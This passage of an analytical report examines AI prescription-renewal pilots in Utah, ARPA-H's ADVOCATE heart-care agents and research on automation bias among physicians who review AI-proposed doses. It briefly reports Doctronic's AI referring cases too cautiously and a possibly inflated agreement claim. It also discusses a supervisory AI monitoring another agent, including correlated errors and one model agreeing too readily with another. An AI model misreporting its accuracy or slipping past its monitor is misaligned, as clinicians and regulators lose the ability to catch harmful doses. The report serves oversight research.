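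Pharmacists also have a narrower power that needs no such agreement. Most states let them supply an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its May 2026 memorandum. In Utah, the pharmacist may give 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed. The Office treats emergency refills as a precedent for renewing a prescription without the patient's full record, but concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them.

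That concession applies even more strongly to dose changes. A nurse who is about to raise the insulin can see that the patient hasn't touched lunch. A pharmacist can insist on a new blood test before raising the warfarin. Both hold their own licence and can decline to follow a protocol's dosing table when it gives an absurd answer. The physicians who write these protocols can leave many exceptions unwritten because they expect a trained person to notice them. When a program applies the same table, someone has to anticipate those exceptions and make sure the program has the data to recognise them.

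### What a real review takes

To review a dose properly, a physician needs the relevant facts, enough time to read them, the knowledge to interpret them and the authority to reject the dose.

A physician who spends 90 seconds on each of forty dose proposals needs an hour to review them. That is enough time to read the latest potassium and kidney results with their dates, look through the drug list and decide, if the screen shows all of this in one place. If four of the forty patients also need a five-minute call to another clinic, the review takes 80 minutes. A physician who has only ten minutes between appointments to review all forty can spend 15 seconds on each.

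The case for prior approval depends heavily on how often physicians notice dangerous proposals. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 heart failure patients and the software makes a proposal for each of them every two weeks. Reviewing the resulting 500 proposals a week takes 12.5 hours, at 90 seconds each. If one proposal in 500 is dangerous and the physician always notices, it takes 12.5 hours of review to stop each dangerous dose. If the physician notices only one in five, it takes 62.5 hours.

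More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the relevant facts. Utah's memorandum lists what a reviewer may miss when they see only a record of past prescriptions: recent laboratory results, trends in blood pressure and heart rate, new diagnoses, allergies, and notes from other visits, which may show that another physician has already stopped the drug. The Office writes that decisions about chronic diseases depend on this kind of information.

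The reviewer also has to know the drug. A dermatologist who can confidently approve an acne cream might not think to ask a heart failure patient about salt substitutes. Physicians may also have the power to refuse but find it hard to use. If approving takes one click, while rejecting means writing an explanation and calling the patient, a physician with a full queue will be tempted to approve. The hospital usually decides how many proposals the physician receives and how much work a refusal creates.

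Much of ordinary medicine would fail this test too. In primary care, according to the same memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, although the Office found little national data on how thorough these reviews are. Comparing software with careful individual review holds it to a higher standard than the care many patients get now.

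### ADVOCATE: a second AI in place of routine approval

ARPA-H wants to move a large part of heart care away from prior approval. Its 2026 call for applications, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)*, describes two AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A clinician would prescribe one of them, the heart agent, to a patient. It would then talk with the patient, read the health record and wearable data, and change existing prescriptions autonomously. This is titration, so it is far closer to the spironolactone case than anything Utah has allowed.

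The January 2026 solicitation covered high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. According to Apadula in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, a consultancy's summary for applicants, a later amendment narrowed the heart agent to heart failure and made a high degree of automation a main criterion for selecting proposals.

The supervisory agent would check the heart agent's decisions in real time. It would estimate the risk of each action and of doing nothing, then either let the action go ahead or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisory agent would stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H hopes this part of the programme will end the practice of having a clinician approve each AI output before it affects a patient's care.

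ARPA-H asks participating health systems to set boundaries for autonomous decisions and to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. A health system could therefore require a signature for every increase in spironolactone or only for some. Either choice would be a medical judgement affecting thousands of patients, probably made by a committee whose members never see them.

ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Stanford University will build the supervisory agent, which is designed to filter out unusual cases, screen outputs against rules and use a slower, more thorough auditing program as the last stage. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. The heart-agent teams must submit their product to the FDA within 24 months of the award.

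The solicitation sets targets for two rounds of testing, one near the end of each of the first two years:

| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Heart agent: appropriate actions, including prescriptions | above 85% | above 95% |
| Heart agent: appropriate triage | above 85% | above 95% |
| Heart agent: serious errors | below 5% | below 3% |
| Supervisory agent: judging the heart agent's accuracy | above 85% | above 95% |
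| Supervisory agent: recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | above 85% | above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging urgency and the risk of intervening | above 90% | above 97% |
| Supervisory agent: judging whether the right team member got the task | above 90% | above 97% |

The heart agent must also do no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy. The first round uses synthetic patient data, and the second uses simulated or actual patients.

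ARPA-H doesn't define a serious error alongside these targets or specify what the percentage is a share of. If 3% refers to dosing decisions, and each patient has one every two weeks, then 1,000 patients would have 26,000 decisions a year and up to 780 serious errors before any supervision, which few hospitals would accept. If 3% refers to test cases that the evaluators have deliberately made difficult, the rate among ordinary patients could be much lower. The second reading is plausible because ARPA-H wants its evaluators to test unusual cases.

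The supervisory agent's targets are also hard to translate into patient safety, because none of them sets a minimum share of serious errors that the agent must stop or a limit on how many sound decisions it may delay. Suppose the agent correctly judges 95% of sound decisions and 95% of seriously wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions that include 30 serious errors, it would stop 28 or 29 of the errors and let one or two through. It would also send about 48 sound decisions to a clinician. The clinician would have about 77 cases to review, which would take about two hours at 90 seconds each, compared with 25 hours for all 1,000. Over the year, about 39 of the 780 serious errors would still reach patients.

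This saves a lot of time, and physicians who approved everything by hand might well miss more than one error in twenty. But the calculation assumes that the two agents make unrelated mistakes. ARPA-H requires developers to build and train the supervisory agent independently of the heart agent, partly to avoid what it calls "AI sycophancy", in which one model agrees too readily with another.

Training the two agents separately would not have helped the patient in the spironolactone case if neither had the result from the other clinic. Both would have used a potassium of 4.6, and the supervisory agent would have had no reason to stop the increase. ARPA-H also asks heart-agent teams to connect to national networks for exchanging health records, which could do more to prevent this kind of error than the supervisory agent.

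In the programme's last 15 months, participating health systems will randomly assign patients to the heart agent or to usual care. They will count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events, an improvement on trials that measured only laboratory values. Kaiser Permanente also plans to run the agents in shadow mode, in which the software makes decisions that do not affect care. Researchers could then compare each proposed dose with the one the physician chose. To learn how much prior approval adds, the health systems would also need a third group, whose physicians approve each of the agent's changes.

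John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that using autonomous AI for heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The American Heart Association supports the programme but does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists. Whyte's concern applies most in a hospital where a cardiologist would otherwise adjust the drugs promptly. In a county with no cardiologist, a patient may stay on the starting dose for a year without the AI.

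### Utah's pilots and their review stages

Utah is testing how to withdraw physician supervision in stages, for simpler decisions than those in ADVOCATE. Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without changing doses. August AI, whose refill pilot the state announced in October 2026, is also limited to renewing prescriptions without changing doses, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla Health starts new treatments, but only acne creams and gels. Utah has waived its own rules for these companies, but they may also need federal permission.

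Doctronic's plan has three phases. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the prescriptions go out, as Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch. They then review the next 1,000 soon after the prescriptions go out, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a newsletter article on the pilot. In the last phase they check a random sample. Nolla moves faster, with stages that HealthDay describes:

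| | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every prescription afterwards | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, for each drug class | first 250 | next 1,000 | random sample |
| Nolla | first 100 patients | next 400 patients, weekly | at least 10%, monthly |

The shorter schedule is easier to defend for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. Doctronic's list includes heart drugs and blood thinners. A weekly check would come too late for some patients taking those drugs, so the move from the first phase to the second matters most for them.

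### How often physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI

The state released early results in May 2026. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician for closer attention. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the pilot, reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals, and judged the AI too cautious in the remaining 31% of referrals.

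For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that a physician disagreed with, and referred almost nine that a physician would have approved. The extra referrals take time, but the reason for having a physician is to stop the six or seven disputed renewals, which would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may have been minor. At about three months, the state had seen none rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, though Doctronic supplied the ratings.

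Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians. In the May results, however, overall agreement across renewals and referrals was about 85%, and it would have been under 94% even if physicians had agreed with every referral. The AI may have improved after May, or the company may count agreement more generously, perhaps by leaving out disagreements it considers harmless. Until Doctronic publishes the number of cases behind the 97%, the 91% figure is more useful because it applies specifically to decisions to renew.

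People also quote a third figure, 99.2%, which appears in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). It comes from a separate clinical study that compared Doctronic's treatment plans with clinicians' plans, not from the Utah pilot.

In October, journalists obtained data covering a longer period, from January to September. Patients made 2,317 refill requests in that time, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is far below the 72% in the May results. The two figures probably measure different things, since many requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list or the patient failed the identity check. But the chance that a patient who requests a refill will get one from the AI still seems to be well below 72%.

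Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If those 13 came from the fewer than 600 completed requests, the rate was above 2%. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, which is consistent with these disagreements because a physician can block a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy during the first phase. The absence of reported harm is therefore encouraging about the AI with physician review, but only weak evidence that the AI is safe alone.

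### What the reviewing physicians could see

Doctronic's reviewers have the authority to refuse a renewal but may lack the information to know when they should. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, say that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not see.

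The patient's own physician cannot block the renewal, but is more likely to have the results than the physician who can. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told the licensing board that individual physicians could not opt out because the service deals directly with patients.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video visit. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records and write down the reason when they decline. A strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults. The Office also argued that the pilot's list already excluded the drugs for which a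 full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The argument about access is serious, but the one about the drug list is weaker, because the signed list included spironolactone, and Pfizer asks for regular potassium tests in everyone who takes it. The memorandum proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill and see a physician at about day 90. It also proposed requiring current laboratory results before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. These sensible limits belong in a standing protocol, and they suggest that the original list relied too much on the reviewers.

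Deliberate misuse is a separate risk. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They wrote that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills and that the state had put residents at risk by going ahead without consulting the board. "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting in March, according to KUER.

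State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. The officials invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

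The officials had good reason to resist the demand for immediate suspension, because while a physician approved every renewal, patients faced little more risk than they do with any online refill service. But the pilot aims to stop reviewing every renewal in advance, and the board's objection will be much harder to answer once that happens. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the company expected in July to move to fully automated refills soon. The panel of five AI specialists overseeing the programme at the time included no doctors.

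The state has since given physicians a larger role. HealthDay reported that Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions. August AI and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises, both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

Independent checking has come more slowly. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic sends the state monthly reports of its own agreement rates, complaints and any harm it learns of. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary which said that, early in the pilot, there were no plans for an independent evaluation. By June the state was considering outside auditors, and by the autumn ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing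 Doctronic's results. They may do this well, but a decision to remove physicians from thousands of renewals calls for reviewers with a budget and a fixed method.

### What 250 reviewed renewals can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one drug class and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each renewal has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 is:

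(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

The chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases falls to 5% when the true error rate is about 1.2%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives the same answer (3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%). So 250 cases without a serious error rule out, with 95% confidence, error rates above 1.2%, but not lower rates. At 1.2%, the next 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

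If the 1,000 renewals in Doctronic's second phase are also free of serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate falls to 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%. But patients in that phase take the drug before anyone checks the renewal, so they bear the risk that the first 250 cases could not rule out. For Nolla, a first stage of 100 patients without a serious error would leave a limit of 3%, and 500 such patients would lower it to 0.6%.

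These limits assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 reviewed cases count as only 125, and the limit doubles to 2.4%. Patients within a drug class also vary widely. If 25 of the 250 have kidney disease and all 25 renewals were sound, the error rate in patients like them could still be as high as 11%. These patients are also the most likely to be harmed by a blood pressure drug that nobody has reconsidered. The count should arguably restart whenever the developer substantially changes the AI.

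Doctronic has had little opportunity to accumulate cases. It had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so if only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two drug classes can have passed it. The 13 flagged renewals also suggest that a run without serious errors may be hard to achieve, although a safety concern is not necessarily a serious error.

When errors are rare, sampling helps less than the percentage reviewed suggests. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a random 10% sample would include at least one of them about 19% of the time. Two bad acne prescriptions are acceptable given what the state might learn, but two bad doses of spironolactone are not, especially as the reviewer might not find them until four weeks later.

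Before a hospital stops approving each dose change, it might reasonably want to rule out a serious error rate above one in 1,000. It would need to review 3,000 changes without finding a serious error. At 90 seconds each, the reviews would take 75 hours, or about two weeks of one physician's time. The hospital would have to repeat them for each drug that carries its own dangers and wait for follow-up blood tests to confirm that the approved doses were right, but the expense is small for a programme that costs tens of millions of dollars.

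## Automation bias: why a physician may sign a wrong dose

Finding no serious error in 3,000 reviewed doses is reassuring only if the reviewers would have noticed one. Researchers have studied how people check automated systems for decades, at first mostly in aviation and process control and later with doctors and pharmacists. In several experiments, people did worse with wrong advice from a machine than with no advice. In others, physicians refused most of the unsafe doses they saw. The results differ partly because some participants had far more time and information than others.

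### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem it fails to flag, even when other available information reveals the mistake. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a physician signs for an incorrect dose of 50 mg because the program proposed it. If the physician overlooks a problem because the program gave no warning, that is an error of omission. For example, a physician who normally notices old test results might stop looking for them once software is supposed to do it.

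Justified trust can also lead a physician to sign a wrong dose. If a program is right 499 times in 500, it is sensible for her not to redo its arithmetic, though she will occasionally sign a bad dose. Her trust becomes a bias when she ignores contrary evidence that she has or could easily get.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, whatever its source. A physician who would have chosen 1,250 mg of vancomycin might settle on 1,750 after seeing 2,000 on the screen or in a colleague's notes. Haste can also lead to a wrong dose, because a physician with 15 seconds per patient may overlook a kidney result even when she is choosing the dose herself.

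Anchoring probably matters least in the spironolactone case, because the physician only had to accept or refuse the label's next step, not estimate a number. Signing for 50 mg may have been an error of commission, and not asking about newer tests may have been an error of omission. Automation bias is a plausible explanation if the screen showed the date of the potassium result and the physician ignored it. If the screen didn't show the date, the physician relied on a program that hid how old the result was. The physician probably also hurried, because the batch contained forty proposals.

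Separating these explanations requires knowing what the same physician would have done with the same chart and no proposal. If she would have ordered a fresh potassium test before doubling the dose, the proposal made her less careful. If she would have chosen 50 mg anyway, it had no effect. Nobody can rerun a real case, but experimenters can give people similar cases with and without the software.

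### Medical students and faulty prescribing alerts

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias, focused on clinical decision support. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review documented how often the bias occurred, what influenced it and what might reduce it. The same group later found that some general practitioners changed a correct prescription to a wrong one after seeing incorrect advice.

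Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) were the first to test automation bias with electronic prescribing alerts, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 Australian medical students in their last two years nine invented patient cases, each with one clearly dangerous drug order, sometimes because the dose was wrong. The students worked through some cases with correct alerts, some with no alerts, and some with faulty software that missed the dangerous order and raised a false alarm about a safe drug.

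| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students had a drug reference on the same system, and the experimenters had told them the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check. Interruptions and longer cases did not clearly change the bias, so distraction alone does not seem to explain it. But this was a weak test, because the longer cases were hardly more difficult than the short ones even without alerts.

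If students always behaved as they did in this study, alerts that caught more than about 41% of the dangerous orders would still have reduced the total number missed. An alert system can therefore make patients safer on average while making prescribers less likely to catch its failures. Lyell and colleagues warn that more accurate automation may make prescribers even less likely to catch them, because people get out of the habit of checking.

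The participants were students, about half of whom missed the dangerous order without any software, and experienced prescribers might do better. In their error of commission, the students withheld a safe drug because of a false warning, whereas the physician in the spironolactone case approved a harmful dose.

### Drug doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor reviewed 16 patient cases on a computer. For each patient, the doctor got either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the facts that had influenced it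 most.

When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid rates differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those of doctors without advice. When they saw other doctors' doses, the difference was 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant. The doctors may have given the AI more weight than they gave their peers, but the two sources recommended different amounts, so the experiment can't cleanly separate trust in a machine from ordinary anchoring. It does show that a dose on a screen can change what an experienced doctor prescribes, but not that any doctor made an error, because experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis. The doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed it, and their years of experience had little or no effect.

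Some of the same researchers then ran the most realistic of these experiments, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025). They put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients, chose doses, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. They then asked whether the physician would stop the AI if it were about to give its dose automatically.

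Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doses for which they asked for a senior opinion, since those would probably have been stopped too. When the nurse, following a script, then argued for one of the unsafe doses, 95% of physicians kept to their decision, and the two who changed theirs were both junior.

This is good evidence that physicians can act as a real safeguard, but the conditions were favourable. The physicians had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, they had no time limit, and the unsafe doses were extreme. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, a rate that would soon make any physician suspicious.

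The experimenters allowed about seven minutes per patient. At that pace, physicians at the clinic with 500 proposals a week would need 58 hours to review them all, compared with 12.5 hours at 90 seconds each.

### Wrong advice from language models

More recent experiments have used language models, mostly for diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and the rest received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

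The physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3% and the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Half of the cases contained an error, so the drop in score on those cases may have been about twice as large. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, and they did not have to follow the advice or read it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, compared with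 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its source more generously. Still, a plausible citation seems to be weak evidence that someone has checked the advice.

Experience reduces automation bias, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

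These tests involve diagnosis, which requires more interpretation than comparing a potassium result with a limit. A physician can check a spironolactone dose quickly if she has the right result, but she has to phone if the result is at a second clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research suggesting that people defer to software more when its advice is hard to verify. If so, automation bias will be worst for doses that depend on missing information.

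### Explanations

Developers often propose that software explain its advice so that the physician can spot a mistake. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who saw an explanation with the AI's recommendation did not change their doses any more than when they saw the recommendation alone. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

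Eye-tracking data from the simulated ward suggest why. Physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its dose was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they already had in mind.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test closer to everyday titration, in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Explanations improved accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few clinicians only a large effect would have been clear. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of software for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians against deliberately poor recommendations.

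Explanations can also worsen automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In the spironolactone case, the software could have given a true explanation based on the old potassium result, which would have made the wrong dose more convincing.

Doctors in the sepsis experiment took about 80 seconds per patient with or without explanations. Displaying the date of each test result in large type would probably be more useful for dosing, but none of these experiments tested that.

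### Showing how sure the software is

A program can also show the physician how likely it is to be wrong. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 US pharmacists who checked whether pictures of pills matched the prescription. Half saw only the AI's assessment of the pill's features, and the others also saw a chart of its confidence.

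When the AI approved the wrong pills, pharmacists with the confidence chart rejected them 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those without it. This is weak evidence that the chart helps, because each pharmacist saw only two such cases. Each group made 30 of these decisions, so the difference is 25 correct rejections against 23. The evidence on speed is stronger. Pharmacists generally decided faster with the chart, except when the AI rejected the right pills.

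*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with a larger effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

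This is the best evidence for any remedy here, and a physician can read a traffic light in a second or two. The signal came from three other language models of different kinds, so it could catch errors the first model missed. But like ARPA-H's supervisory agent, those models could not make up for a missing test result. In the spironolactone case, a light that turned amber because the potassium result was five weeks old would have been more useful.

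### Training and accountability

All the physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias, but not whether the training helped. A trial that gave the same wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians could answer that question.

Older flight simulations offer some support for training. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports that participants did better when researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Lyell and colleagues, however, conclude from earlier research that training, prompts to verify and practice with failing systems have had little success.

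Making people answerable for their overall performance or accuracy also reduced the bias in flight simulations. This modestly supports holding whoever signs the prescription responsible, but only if that person can check the advice. A pilot with working instruments can do that more easily than a physician whose patient had a blood test elsewhere.

### Deciding before seeing the dose

The physicians in the simulated ward did well after choosing their own dose first, which suggests hiding the software's proposal until the physician has entered a dose, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be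 due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%.

Clinicians did somewhat better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The AI in this trial also echoed the clinicians when it had been given their answers. In a sample of cases, it listed all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. Dosing software can avoid this problem by calculating its dose without using the physician's dose as an input.

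Deciding before seeing the advice also did not protect every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Physicians recorded their own answers first, yet abandoned about a third of their correct ones for wrong ones. Earlier research conflicts. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which physicians were more accurate when the advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse with this order because they rarely revised their first judgement.

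Everett and colleagues found that clinicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. Over forty cases, this would add 38 to 61 minutes. Choosing a dose takes less time than working through a diagnosis, so the added time should be shorter, but a physician with only ten minutes for the whole batch would not have time for it.

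### Forced delay

Software could also make the physician wait before signing. Kim and colleagues tested a similar pause with 50 pharmacists. When a pharmacist's decision conflicted with the AI's, a prompt appeared to confirm or change the decision. The researchers measured trust in the AI, so the results do not show whether the pause prevented errors. Trust fell most sharply when the prompt appeared after a correct decision.

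This kind of prompt works only if the software has information the physician lacks. If the physician in the spironolactone case had first chosen to stay at 25 mg, the message would have pushed her towards 50 mg.

A fixed delay for every dose has even less support, since none of these experiments tested one. A compulsory 30-second delay would add 20 minutes to a batch of forty doses, and the physician could use that time to answer email instead of reviewing them. A clinic with 20 minutes to spare would do better to call the few patients whose test results are old.

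### Good advice that physicians refuse

Physicians also reject advice they should take. In the simulated ward, they said they would stop 29% of the safe doses. At that rate, physicians in a clinic where one proposed dose in 500 was dangerous would refuse about 145 of the 499 safe doses. Some of those refusals would be reasonable, because physicians often disagree about a dose, but others would leave a patient on too little of a useful drug.

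Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who had answered wrongly accepted the model's correct answer only 64.3% of the time. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with an earlier model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in that experiment scored 76% with access to the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

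A remedy that only makes physicians more suspicious of the software will lead them to reject some correct doses, so some patients will miss a dose they need. A good remedy would make physicians more suspicious of wrong doses in particular, which requires giving them information that helps tell wrong doses from correct ones. A high override rate does not by itself show that physicians are checking carefully, because it could also come from general distrust of the software.

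### Signing routine changes for months

In these experiments, typically between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. If one proposal in 500 were dangerous, a physician who signs forty a day would see one about every two and a half weeks, after approving hundreds of sound doses. A one-hour experiment can't reproduce the effect of those approvals on her attention, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the 83% from the simulated ward would hold in a busy clinic.

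Other differences might make the physician less likely to sign a wrong dose. She may have known the patient for years, and she faces real consequences, including a possible malpractice claim, if the dose she signs is harmful.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from patients' results which AI proposals to distrust, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician managed 60 imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as likely or unlikely to respond to a drug, and saw immediately whether each one recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

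Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others, and after 60 patients they still believed it worked better in the first group. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians rated it as moderately effective. Following the label was partly reasonable, because the disease was fictitious and the physicians knew almost nothing else about the patients. But they saw every outcome immediately, whereas a physician who changes a heart failure tablet may wait weeks for a blood test, and another clinic may treat the patient if something goes wrong.

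*Black Box Warning* describes a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians had the tracing in front of them and corrected most of the errors, but those who did not check it exposed patients to a risk of serious bleeding.

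The staff who stopped correcting the computer in the 1998 warfarin trial may have learned that its doses were good, or they may have grown tired of checking. To tell which, a clinic could occasionally insert a test proposal with a known error and block it before it reached a patient. If physicians caught most of the test errors in the first month but few in the sixth, the clinic would know that its prior approval had become less effective at catching errors.

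### Loss of skill

Physicians who rarely choose a dose themselves may become worse at it, and therefore worse at judging the software's doses. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about overreliance among trainees come partly from viewpoint and survey papers, which record fears and beliefs but do not measure changes in ability. None of the dosing experiments described here retested physicians without the software after months of using it.

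The risk probably differs between experienced and new physicians. A cardiologist who has adjusted spironolactone hundreds of times before using dosing software may lose some of that skill. A new physician who has only ever approved the software's proposals may never learn to ask when the patient's potassium was last measured. A clinic could guard against both problems by having physicians choose one dose in twenty (two in a batch of forty) without seeing the software's proposal. The software could still check those doses before the prescriptions went out.

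## Override rates: what they measure and what they miss

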